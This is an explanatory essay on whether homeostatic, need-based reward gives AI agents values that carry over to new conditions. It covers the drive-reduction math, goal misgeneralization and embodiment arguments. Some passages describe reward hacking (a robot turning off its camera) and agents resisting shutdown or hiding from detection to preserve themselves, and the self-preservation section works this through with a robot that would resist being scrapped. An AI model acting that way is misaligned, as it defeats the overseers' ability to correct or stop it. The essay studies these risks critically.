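# Whether homeostatic valence grounds values that generalize off-distribution

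## What homeostatic valence is, and three meanings of "generalize"

Homeostasis is how a living thing keeps internal quantities, such as its temperature or the sodium in its blood, within a range compatible with life. The physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word in the 1920s, building on Claude Bernard's earlier idea of a constant "internal environment". An event's homeostatic valence is how good or bad it is for the organism in this respect. The event is good if it moves one of these quantities toward its proper range and bad if it moves one away.

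Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think homeostatic valence is a better foundation for an artificial agent's values than the rules or scores its designers usually assign. Agents that learn from those rules or scores sometimes go wrong when conditions differ from their training. These researchers argue that an agent with its own needs carries its standard of good and bad with it, so it should value the right things even in unfamiliar places. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "value the right things" means.

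### An agent with one need

A small, hypothetical weeding robot digests wild berries for power. The only internal quantity that matters to its working is an energy level from 0 to 100. Work uses a little energy every minute, each berry adds 20, and at 0 the robot stops for good. Its designers give it a target of 70. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of such designs, describes almost the same rule, in which the level rises when the agent consumes the resource and falls slightly at every other step.

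The robot's energy level is its regulated variable, a quantity that the agent's own activity keeps within a range. The target of 70 is the set-point. The drive measures how far the current state is from the set-point. With a single variable, the drive can be the difference between the two, so at an energy of 40 the drive is 30, which one could call hunger.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) defines the reward of an outcome as the fall in drive that it causes. Suppose the robot eats a berry when its energy is 40. Its energy rises to 60, the drive falls from 30 to 10, and the reward is +20. If its energy is 60, the same berry takes it to 80, the drive is 10 both before and after, and the reward is zero. If its energy is already at the target of 70, the berry takes it 20 too high and the reward is −20. The berry's value depends on the state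 of the agent that eats it, which is much of the approach's appeal.

The robot's set-point is a number in memory, but an animal's is a useful simplification, which limits how well the robot can stand in for an animal. The idea of a fixed target with a mechanism that corrects departures from it comes from cybernetics, the mid-century science of control, and is modelled on the thermostat. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, point out that physiologists dispute whether bodies contain any such reference value for temperature, glucose or weight. Some prefer to talk of "settling points", levels that result from several processes balancing, not from a target. Healthy levels also change, as body temperature does between day and night or in a fever.

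The other qualification is that labelling a variable "energy" doesn't make it a need. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, the psychologist Zare (2026) distinguishes needs by their consequences. A system can ignore or overwrite text that describes a low battery, but a flat battery limits what the system can do next, however the system represents it. The robot's energy variable meets this criterion because the robot stops when its energy reaches 0.

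### Functional and felt valence

"Valence" ordinarily refers to how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, which raises the question of whether a berry-eating robot has any. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophy paper, distinguishes felt valence, which is conscious pleasantness or unpleasantness, from functional valence, which is a state that plays the causal role of pleasant and unpleasant states whether or not anyone experiences it. Such a state is positive or negative, comes in degrees, arises in response to what is happening now, and pushes the agent toward more or less of it. It also shifts with the body's condition, as when food is more pleasant to someone who is hungry than to someone who is full.

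The robot's reward signal has a sign and a size, depends on bodily condition in the right way, and, if the robot learns from it, makes some actions more likely and others less likely. By these criteria, it is functional valence in at least a minimal sense. Williams would require more, because a preference or a judgement about value can also rank outcomes without being a state that is good or bad to be in. The minimal sense is enough for the question of generalization, because what matters there is that the signal ranks outcomes and that behaviour comes to depend on the ranking.

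Some theories of felt valence resemble the drive account. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) proposes that feeling is movement relative to the limits beyond which a system stops sustaining itself (roughly, death), and that only movement caused by internal inputs counts. Valence is then a change rather than a level, as in drive reduction. But the reference point is death, which physics fixes, while the robot's reference point is a target that somebody chose. The hypothesis implies that organisms have felt valence and that language models and externally powered machines don't. What follows doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is right, because two robots with the same signal and learning rule would eat the same berries even if one felt hungry and the other felt nothing.

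### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the standard version, as Yoshida and colleagues note, the designer decides what earns reward. The weeding robot's designers could have given it one point for each berry it eats. At an energy of 40, eating earns reward under both the points scheme and drive reduction. At 95, it earns reward only under the points scheme, so the robot with the points keeps eating.

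Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs. According to *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026), most current AI models instead optimize external valuations, which come from engineers, preference data or task objectives, and have none grounded in their own persistence.

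The line between internal and external reward is blurry. Moerland and colleagues observe that an animal's brain computes all reward, including the reward for food in the outside world. The robot's "own" standard is a number its designers chose. With more than one variable, they would also have to choose weights to set how much thirst counts relative to hunger. So calling a reward internal means only that it depends on the agent's internal state, regardless of who wrote the reward function or whether it is a good one.

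A learned proxy is a feature or goal that the agent pursues because it went together with reward in training. The robot cannot measure the energy in a berry before digesting it, so it has to estimate the berry's effect on its energy level from colour or taste. Yoshida and colleagues describe models in which the agent estimates this effect from taste, using a link between the two that is either inborn or learned. If everything red in the training field is nutritious, "go for red things when low" and "restore energy" produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so nothing in the training favours the second over the first.

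Agents do pick up proxies like this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to that end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for.

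They also give the example of evolution, which selects for reproductive success, while people mostly care about things like food and love. On this view, hunger is itself a proxy for reproductive success. A standard can belong entirely to the agent and still stand in for the objective that shaped it, and it serves that objective only as long as the two stay correlated.

### New conditions

The training distribution is the range of situations an agent met while learning, together with how often it met them. For the robot, that is a sunlit field of red berries worth 20 each. Off-distribution means outside that range, such as at dusk, when the same berries look brown to the robot. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night, so its inputs change but their meaning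 does not.

In concept shift, by contrast, the inputs look the same but their meaning changes. In a second field the berries are just as red, but the robot uses 10 units of energy to digest each one. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) reports that a network with some homeostatic features adapts better to this kind of change.

### Three questions

In the second field, the robot starts with its energy at 40. Its standard of evaluation has stayed the same, because the set-point is still 70. The first red berry lowers its energy from 40 to 30, so the drive rises from 30 to 40 and the reward is −10, as it should be.

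Whether the robot's behaviour still serves that standard is a separate question. If the robot learned in the first field to eat red things when its energy is low, and learns nothing further, it will eat another berry. Its hunger makes things worse, because each berry lowers its energy and lower energy makes it eat more, until it stops for good after at most four berries.

The third question is whether the result is what the designers, or other people, wanted. It isn't, because they wanted a weeded field and the robot died in it. So the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the other two is no, but anyone who had inspected only the reward signal would have reported that the robot's values generalized perfectly.

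Other combinations are also possible. Suppose the only food within reach is the farmer's strawberry crop, which is as nutritious as the wild berries were. The robot keeps its energy near 70 all summer by eating the whole crop. Its standard has held and its behaviour serves that standard well, but the farmer has lost the strawberries. More generally, *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* distinguishes valence, which ties valuation to the system's own persistence, from alignment, which ties it to human goals, and describes the two as related but not identical. Zare thinks artificial agents should have stakes of their own before anyone credits them with emotions, but grants that such stakes do not guarantee values compatible with ours and that a self-preserving system can be dangerous.

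Human goals also change. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on learning after deployment, lists evolving goals among the changes that deployed agents face, as when regulations or the priorities of the people in charge shift. If the farmer decides in July to leave the wild berries for the birds, the robot's energy level won't reflect that decision.

A "no" to the first question isn't necessarily a failure, either. A robot that raised its set-point to 85 before a week without berries would have changed its standard, and might serve itself and the farmer better. Physiologists use the term allostasis for this kind of regulation, which acts on predicted needs and can change the set-points themselves. A constant standard is therefore not sufficient for good results, and not always necessary. But it is the easiest of the three things to secure in an artificial agent, since a designer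 can simply leave the set-point unchanged in the code, and people may wrongly count it as success on the other two.

### Frozen agents and continuing learners

The robot died in the second field because it had stopped learning. The same homeostatic design can perform very differently in a frozen agent, which no longer learns once deployed, than in a continuing learner, which still learns from its reward signal.

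Most deployed agents that learned from reward, such as the Go program AlphaGo, are frozen after training, according to Behdin and colleagues, who call this practice "train-then-fix". Their exceptions include Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders and the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, which used users' responses to produce a new version of the model every two hours or so. Language models are mostly frozen too. *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains that developers adjust a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) in large batches before release, and that a user's praise in a chat does not change them.

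A frozen agent can still respond to its needs. The robot's energy level is one of its inputs, so it can eat when low and leave berries alone when full without learning anything. But it cannot revise its estimate of what a berry does, so the negative reward changes nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports this in a simulated agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner even though it could observe its own reward going down.

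An agent that keeps learning can correct its mistakes if it learns in time. The robot starts at 40 and loses 10 per berry, so it has three mistakes to learn from before the fourth kills it, and fewer counting the energy that work uses. Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that never stopped learning, in a small grid world where it earned reward by chopping trees and where trees grew back faster the more of them were left. The reward was correct throughout, but as the agent got better at chopping, it cleared most of its environments completely. It then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to chop sustainably. In versions where no tree could return once all were gone, it drove them extinct and could not recover.

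Some systems fall in between. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) kept a language model's weights frozen but added a memory, a product of their own company, that turned feedback on each finished task into short written rules for later ones. On simulated banking requests, feedback limited to success or failure raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of the same model without the memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. A frozen model with such a memory counts as a continuing learner here if the feedback includes its homeostatic signal.

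A good result from an agent that keeps learning during the test supports the claim that homeostatic signals help an agent recover from mistakes it can survive. The stronger claim, that such an agent gets new situations right the first time, needs evidence from an agent that has stopped learning or from a learning agent's first few moments in a new situation.

The three questions have not been studied equally. Mathematical proofs can show that an agent that maximizes drive-reduction reward also keeps its variables near their set-points, as long as the assumptions about learning and the environment hold. Experiments with trained and simulated agents mostly test whether behaviour still serves the standard, because the experimenter can change the environment and observe what the agent does. In animals, researchers can create a need the animal has never had and see how it behaves before it has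 had a chance to learn. People and animals whose regulation has gone wrong provide the best test of whether the standard itself stays the same. Almost none of this work addresses what other people want, except for simulations that build one agent's needs into another's.

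## The argument that bodily needs give values that transfer

AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals those are. They argue that in an unpredictable world, an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its own "meta-goal", as living things do. They doubt whether an agent should be called intelligent if it follows orders even when doing so endangers itself and therefore its ability to carry out later orders. The philosopher Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, illustrates the point with a network that recognizes threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid them.

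Man and Damasio envisioned soft robots, built from pliable materials and regulated by something like homeostasis. They predicted that such machines would have equivalents of feeling and work better across a range of environments. The argument about generalization grew out of the second prediction.

Doubts about rules also motivate the argument. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's university, Crable reports the psychologist Jonas Kaplan's view that nobody can foresee every decision an AI system might make in complex work and put a guardrail around it. One risk the article describes is that a program that schedules surgery could begin to favour patients with better insurance over sicker ones. On this view, training a model to recognize emotions and respond with suitable sympathy isn't enough, because human sociopaths learn to do the same.

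None of the proponents sets the argument out in steps, but one can reconstruct it from their texts as four premises:

1. An agent's needs stay the same when its environment changes.
2. Whatever happens, the agent can check the outcome against its needs.
3. The values it derives from these checks therefore transfer to new environments.
4. The agent can understand the needs of others through its own, and so come to care about them.

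If needs persist, the standard of evaluation stays the same in new conditions, and if the derived values also transfer, behaviour keeps serving that standard. Only the premise about others concerns what other people want. Without it, the argument would support only the conclusion that robots would be good at looking after themselves.

### Needs that persist, and a way to check them

Most of these authors agree that an agent's bodily needs persist when its environment changes. Sims holds that every organism has to stay within the range of states that keeps it alive, and that its other tasks matter because they serve that one. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue from physics that an embodied agent is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage its sensors, its motors and the process that chooses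 its actions. Unless the agent counters this damage, it drifts toward a "terminal state", from which it can't recover and in which nothing it does makes any difference. It needs to avoid such states in every environment. They measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy it would take to undo. Taking the lid off a jar is easy to undo, smashing the jar is hard to undo, and a terminal state can't be undone with any amount of effort.

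The neuropsychologist Mark Solms gives the clearest version of the idea that an agent can always check an outcome against its needs. His *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (2021) treats feeling as a form of homeostasis in which moving away from a viable state feels bad and moving back toward it feels good. Reflexes and instincts handle the situations that evolution has prepared an animal for, while feeling is for situations where no ready-made response fits.

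Solms's example is someone trying to escape from a room full of carbon dioxide. The person has never been in a burning building and can't predict which way leads out, but the alarm of suffocation grows or fades as they move, and they can steer by that. The signal carries information about the body, so it works without any knowledge of the building. This is a good example for the proponents because the person responds correctly to a new situation before having any chance to learn.

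Solms adds that needs of different kinds can't be added together, a complication that doesn't arise for a robot with one energy level. Fear at 5 out of 10 and sleepiness at 9 out of 10 do not make a total need of 14 out of 20 that a nap might reduce. An animal has to meet each need separately, and which comes first depends on the circumstances. In Solms's account, a region of the midbrain ranks the needs in light of the current opportunities.

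### From checking outcomes to values that transfer

Christov-Moore and colleagues offer the fullest account of why values that rest on needs should transfer. An agent that has to stay alive for a long time in a changing world does best, they argue, by maximizing its empowerment, which is roughly how much its actions can influence what happens next. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, writes this as the mutual information between an agent's actions *A* and the states *S* that result:

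I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) measures how varied the resulting states are, and H(S | A) measures how uncertain they remain once we know which action the agent took. A robot that chooses evenly among four directions, and reliably ends up in a different place for each, scores 2 bits. If it can only go forward or back in a corridor, it scores 1 bit. A dead robot scores 0, because every action leads to the same state. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore avoids death, and situations that would narrow its options later, without separate instructions.

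The next step in the argument is that an agent has to learn what causes what to keep its options open in circumstances it can't foresee. Causal knowledge carries over to new settings better than a habit that happened to work in one of them.

The account also relies on the agent being vulnerable. An environment that can alter an agent's sensors and decision-making can damage them, but it can also change the agent deeply enough to suit new conditions. Christov-Moore and colleagues define valence as a change in the agent's predicted ability to avoid terminal states. Stress is a bad prediction that the agent can't resolve at once, and it signals that the agent should revise its model of the world, its behaviour or both. Severe stress can open more of the agent to revision. This process requires an agent that keeps learning, and the account gives no reason to expect that a frozen agent, which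 has the same needs but no longer learns, would cope with new conditions.

### Kiefer's argument from missing motives

The philosopher Alex Kiefer begins with machines that lack needs. (Kiefer and Damasio both helped write the 2025 paper on embodiment, so these texts are not independent sources.) Training on human feedback constrains what a model does, but it may not produce anything like human motivation. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent is guided only by its reward function, so if it finds a way to raise its score without doing the job, it has no reason to hold back. A cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess may avoid looking at messy rooms or turn off its camera. Kiefer expects this tendency, called reward hacking, to grow as agents become more capable.

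Kiefer sees some merit in homeostatic objectives as a remedy but ultimately sets them aside. A "paperclip stabilizer", which aims to maintain a certain number of paperclips, is less alarming than the imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. But Kiefer thinks a fixed function written in code is the wrong kind of thing to govern an agent. Living things can change their own control systems, including the set-points. The numbered argument depends on a fixed standard, whereas Kiefer considers a standard that the agent can never revise part of what is wrong with simulated agents.

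One could reconcile the two by saying that the need to stay alive persists while particular set-points move. But then some mechanism has to determine how far each set-point should move in unfamiliar conditions, and that mechanism has to generalize too.

The prediction about reward hacking is also weaker than it first appears. Humans have plenty of motivation of their own, yet some take drugs to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Kiefer gives this as a human example of "wireheading", the kind of reward hacking in which an agent modifies its own sensors to get more reward. Kiefer regards such drug use as pathological and claims only that the right kind of motivation rules out short-sighted hacking "as a rule".

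### Physical bodies and conscious feelings

The proponents disagree about what counts as a need. Man and colleagues apply much the same test as Zare, which is whether a system's own activity can harm its ability to function. They argue that earlier "homeostatic" neural networks failed this test because designers had simply programmed them to keep some arbitrary value within a range. Software can pass, as their homeostatic classifier did, because its classifications altered its own learning rate. Crable describes Damasio's proposal more loosely, saying that programmers would have an AI perceive certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance, which alone would not pass the test.

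Sims notes that in simulations of evolution, the designers choose both the parameters and the measure of fitness. Even so, Sims doesn't think machines need biology, and suggests that processes functionally similar to those of living things may be enough. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat embodiment as a matter of degree and list ways to impose it in a simulation, such as vision that blurs as energy runs down, motors that weaken with wear and memories that decay. But they insist that an agent isn't mortal in their sense if "death" merely restarts the episode, as it does in most simulations.

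Kiefer rejects simulated needs altogether. Random physical fluctuations help shape what an organism does, but a digital computer has to suppress them or its program fails. Kiefer compares the program to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message depends only on their shape, so anything else that glowed would work as well as fire. On this view, an agent has motives of its own only if its physical dynamics directly implement its thinking, so that the software ceases to exist when the hardware does.

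A simulated need seems to count for the question of whether behaviour generalizes, provided that it has consequences the agent can't escape within its own world. Kiefer's argument is mainly about whether the agent values anything, but Kiefer also concludes that alignment without real agency behind it can't be trusted to hold in untried conditions. The point about fluctuations doesn't show which conditions would break that alignment, or what a digital agent with the same needs would do wrong in them.

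A physical body has an advantage over a simulated one because a simulation contains only the hazards somebody wrote into it, while a real weeding robot can also rust or fall into a ditch. But having a body doesn't give the robot the sensors to notice these harms. Its energy level doesn't register rust, for example, and the robot can't care about damage it can't detect.

The authors differ less sharply on consciousness. Solms thinks a feeling that nobody feels makes no sense. In IAI's *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, Antonio and Hanna Damasio propose that consciousness starts with homeostatic feelings such as hunger and thirst. Closer to Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* describes these feelings as representing how near an organism's state is to the homeostatic ideal, so they are closely related to the drive. But Man and Damasio ask only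 for "equivalents to feeling" in machines, and Sims's version of self-concern involves no self-awareness. Kiefer's argument is about motivation, though he suspects that consciousness has similar requirements.

Even Solms, whose position depends most on consciousness, accepts that a mechanism without consciousness might have done the same biological job equally well, just as legs are not the only way to move around.

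### Whether a constant standard leads to correct behaviour

The weeding robot in the second field kept its set-point and still died, but a proponent could fairly blame this on its inability to learn. A person who can feel and learn is a harder test for the argument.

The escape from the burning building depends on a link between oxygen and carbon dioxide. People need oxygen, but the alarm of suffocation responds mostly to carbon dioxide. In a sealed room, oxygen falls as carbon dioxide rises, so the alarm tracks the need. A person who climbs into a tank full of nitrogen gets no oxygen but still breathes out carbon dioxide as usual, so they feel little or no distress and can pass out within a few breaths. Their need for oxygen hasn't changed and the alarm is working normally. It fails because an organism can detect only a signal of its need, and evolution fitted that signal to the air its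 ancestors breathed.

Even an accurate signal covers only the present. The air in a cupboard may be better than the air in the corridor that leads to the exit, so someone who follows the feeling of relief will end up in the cupboard. Planning ahead would help, and Christov-Moore and colleagues have their agent judge events by its predicted prospects. But the predictions come from a learned model of the world, which is the part of the agent most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. An agent that waits for its body to respond learns of the harm late, perhaps too late. Acting on predictions can prevent the harm, but only as far as the agent's learning carries over to the new conditions.

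The same difficulty affects their hope that mortal agents will become cautious about drastic actions after experiencing irreversible change directly. By their definition, no agent can learn from reaching a terminal state. It would have to generalize from broken jars and worn-out sensors to a kind of loss it has never experienced, so the argument assumes part of what it is meant to explain. Animals have partly escaped this problem because natural selection shaped their fears over a great many deaths.

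Having several needs makes the problem worse. An exhausted climber who sits down to sleep in the snow may sense both cold and fatigue accurately but put them in the wrong order. If the right order depends on circumstances, as Solms says, unchanging needs don't guarantee the right choice in new circumstances.

Proponents answer these objections by appealing to learning. Solms holds that choices which reliably satisfy a need lastingly change an organism's predictions, and Christov-Moore and colleagues propose that stress triggers revision. This is a good answer for mistakes the agent survives. But Solms also describes the aim of such learning as automaticity, meaning responses so dependable that they no longer require feeling. Until something goes noticeably wrong, an animal with such responses acts on habit, much like the frozen robot.

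Part of the argument still holds. After deployment there is often nobody to give rewards, so an agent trained on them has nothing to correct itself by. A homeostatic agent still has an internal signal of whether its needs are being met. This helps it correct errors, but falls well short of guaranteeing good values.

### From one's own needs to other people's

Human sociopaths are a problem for the proponents. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, states the difficulty in its title. Psychopaths have bodies, get hungry and can die, so their own vulnerability is not enough to make them care about others. Crable's article adds to the problem by claiming that an AI feels nothing at all, whereas human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves. Making a machine vulnerable would give it the fear for itself that sociopaths already have.

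In Crable's article, Damasio says that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". This requirement goes beyond vulnerability, and somebody has to build it in. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this when they cite simulations in which agents cared for a partner only if their own drive included the partner's need.

Understanding others through one's own needs also works only as far as the needs are alike. The weeding robot could perhaps understand the farmer's hunger by comparing it to a low energy level, but it has nothing of its own to compare with the farmer's wish to leave some berries for the birds. It might learn about that wish by watching the farmer, but then its own needs contribute nothing to what it learns. Understanding a need also doesn't oblige anyone to meet it, since even a swindler has to understand what people want.

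Christov-Moore and colleagues give two arguments that care will still develop. One is that agents who share a world can usually achieve more together than apart, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will protect the others it depends on. They limit this claim to agents that are interdependent enough, and they accept that agents may restrict one another when options look scarce. But this kind of care lasts only as long as the dependence. If a machine needs people during training but not afterwards, it has moved off-distribution in the respect that matters most to those people.

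The paper's other argument is that an embodied agent has no fixed boundary between itself and its surroundings. It may come to treat whatever it can predict and coordinate with as part of itself, and so look after other agents as it looks after its own limbs. Its care would then depend less on getting something in return, but it would favor those who are easiest to predict and coordinate with. This is a problem for eldercare, one of the paper's intended uses. A resident with advanced dementia is hard to predict and can't reliably coordinate with anyone, so would presumably be among the last the agent came to treat as part of itself.

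Another question is whether a machine needs to share feelings to treat people well. Schaich Borg and Read argue in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that different applications call for different combinations of the abilities people associate with empathy. The surgery scheduler might need only to rank patients by how ill they are and keep doing so, with no distress of its own. Damasio's side can answer that this describes good behaviour but doesn't explain what would maintain it when conditions change. That is fair, but Kaplan warns that a model flexible enough to do good things nobody anticipated can also do bad ones. His warning applies to both sides, because a machine with needs would be flexible too.

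### Self-preserving machines

Man and colleagues raise the most obvious worry themselves when they ask what could go wrong with robots optimized for self-preservation. Their answer, taken from Man and Damasio's original proposal, is to give the robots more feelings so that they can understand the self-interest of others and have empathy.

A machine given empathy still cares about its own needs. Suppose the weeding robot counts the farmer's troubles along with its own, and the farmer wants to scrap it. The robot treats being scrapped as an energy of 0 and a drive of 70. Keeping an unwanted robot is a nuisance to the farmer, say 10 on the same scale. A robot that is at its target and weighs the two equally will resist. It would accept being scrapped only if it gave the farmer's troubles more than seven times the weight of its own, and its vulnerability gives the designers no reason to choose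 such a weight. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown could simply teach it to avoid detection. A machine that wants to avoid shutdown for its own sake would always have that incentive.

Christov-Moore and colleagues grant that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. The first claim may be right, but an agent motivated to persist could still be a serious danger. People and machines could also share the priority of continuing to exist and still disagree completely about which of them should be shut down.

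Kiefer disputes the assumption that living things are fundamentally driven by self-preservation. In Kiefer's view, they are driven by a tendency toward variation and change, and clinging to one's present form at all costs is characteristic of cancer. A reflective agent driven by a tendency toward change wouldn't be compelled to save itself. Self-interest would still be a concern, but designers could address it through upbringing and culture, as people do with each other, because the agent would be capable of valuing something. Kiefer admits that on this account plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, and that agreement on particular goals also requires a similar culture and history of learning. The argument therefore shows, at most, that such an agent could have values, and their content would have to be settled in some other way.

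Adding feelings may also harm the machine. Solms believes that engineers could in principle build a conscious artificial system, but urges extreme caution about trying. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of the field, cites a call for a moratorium on such research until 2050 because a conscious machine might be able to suffer.

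## What the mathematics of drive-based reward guarantees

The argument from bodily needs assumes that an agent rewarded for meeting its needs will learn to keep itself in good condition. Keramati and Gutkin proved a version of this. Their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, combines control models of the body with reinforcement learning. The control models explained why an animal corrects a deficit, but not how it plans its search for food in an uncertain world. Reinforcement learning explained how animals learn such plans from reward, but took the reward as given.

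### From internal state to reward

In this theory, the condition of the body is a point H in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. The set-point H* is another point in the same space. The drive D measures how far apart they are:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

If an outcome changes the state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

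The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive grows as the state gets worse. With one variable and n = m, the drive is the gap between state and set-point, as it was for the weeding robot. With n = 4 and m = 2, it is the square of the gap. A berry that narrows the robot's food gap from 30 to 10 then gives a reward of 800 (900 − 100), while the same berry narrowing the gap from 20 to 0 gives 400. If the robot in the second case is also 30 units short of water, the reward falls to about 85, because thirst makes up most of the combined drive.

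Keramati and Gutkin show that when the exponents satisfy n > m > 1, food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent and less rewarding to an agent with another pressing need. Animals show both effects. As examples of the second, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a calcium shortage reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Under the same condition, the agent also prefers a steady supply to a risky one with the same average.

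Solms objected that needs of different kinds can't be added. The formula merges them into a single number, though not by simple addition. The trade-off between food and water depends on the exponents and on the units for each variable. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution tuned the exponents and the set-point in animals.

### Why maximizing reward minimizes deviation

Reinforcement-learning agents usually discount the future. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on, where γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂, D₃ for the drive after each step. The discounted sum of rewards is then

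(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ appears once with a minus sign and again, one step later, with a plus sign and a factor of γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, D₂ leaves −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting the terms gives

discounted rewards = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its starting deviation. The last bracket is the discounted sum of all its later deviations. As long as γ is below 1, a larger sum lowers the total reward. The theory's main result is therefore that the policy that collects the most reward also keeps this sum lowest.

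It fails if γ is exactly 1. The factor (1 − γ) is then zero, all the intermediate drives cancel, and the total is just the first drive minus the last. Suppose the weeding robot starts at an energy of 40, with its target at 70, and can reach the target in three steps by either of two routes:

| Route | Energy | Drive after each step | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
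| Recovers at once | 40, 60, 70, 70 | 10, 0, 0 | 29 | 30 |
| Runs down first | 40, 20, 40, 70 | 50, 30, 0 | 22.3 | 30 |

Without discounting, the robot has no reason to avoid running down to 20 first, or to 1, if it recovers by the end. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk in the hills between two fixed points, where every route gives the same net change in height. Only a walker who cares more about height in the near future has a reason to get down into the valley quickly and stay there. Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount future rewards.

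Discounting can lead a reward-maximizing agent to accept a large later harm for a small immediate benefit. At γ = 0.9, a harm fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its size. An action that lowers the drive by 10 now and raises it by 100 fifty steps later therefore adds about 9.5 to the total discounted reward, so the agent will accept it. The theorem guarantees the lowest *discounted* deviation, which can be quite different from a long and healthy life.

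The original proof also covers only paths that end exactly at the set-point. If a path ends elsewhere, say at a drive of 70, the sum has a leftover term, and the total is the same as if the agent had stayed at 70 forever. So an agent that dies at a drive of 70, after which its rewards stop, scores as well as one that survives indefinitely at 70, and better than one that survives at 90. Designers who want an agent to avoid death in particular have to add a penalty for it.

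*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) removed the restriction on endings by proving the equivalence in continuous time, for states that stay within bounds. It also made the model more realistic. In the first model, the internal state changed only when the agent acted, so an agent that had reached its set-point could stop acting forever. In the 2021 model, the body runs down by itself and the agent also gets tired. The simulated agent started with no knowledge of its body or surroundings, and learned where to find the resources it was short of.

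### What the theorem leaves open

The derivation does not require D to relate to a body. If D were the number of weeds in the field, and the robot earned reward for each fall in that number, the same algebra would prove that maximizing reward minimizes weeds. The theorem shows that rewarding reductions in any quantity is a sound way to keep it low. It gives no reason to think that a bodily quantity leads to better generalization than one an engineer made up.

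The equation also shows that the best policy would be the same if the agent lost points at every step in proportion to its drive. Yoshida and colleagues connect this to reward shaping, which gives a learner extra reward for progress so that it learns sooner. Rewarding the fall in drive gives the robot immediate feedback that a berry helped, without changing which behaviour is best.

The result also concerns the best policy for a given environment. Eating red berries when low on energy was close to the best policy in the first field but fatal in the second. An agent that always had the best policy for its current environment would have no problem with generalization. The theorem holds in both fields, but it doesn't establish what a network trained in the first has learned or what it will do in the second. Laurencon and colleagues left it to future work to prove that their learning algorithm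 is stable even in the environment where the agent learns.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated learning in a very simple case, which bears on the worry that no agent can learn from its own death. Their agent began 30 units from its set-point with no prior knowledge, and could move its internal state up or down one unit at a time. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set-point. In a larger run of 100,000 agents with 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. An agent that wanders outward at random will probably turn back soon, and each outward step is slightly punished, which makes the agent less likely to go that way again.

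This answer works where harm comes gradually. It doesn't help with a berry that kills at the first bite, or with a tank of nitrogen, because there are no small steps to learn from. The simulated agents also stayed within bounds when γ was 1, where the theorem guarantees nothing, so their safety came from the small steps and not from the equivalence.

Keramati and Gutkin assume, rather than prove, that the standard of evaluation stays the same in new conditions. They treat the set-point as fixed and assume that the agent senses its internal state without noise. Their theory doesn't include other people's wishes unless someone adds a regulated variable for them. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain social rewards or the pleasure of novelty, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young.

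### Reward from an estimated effect

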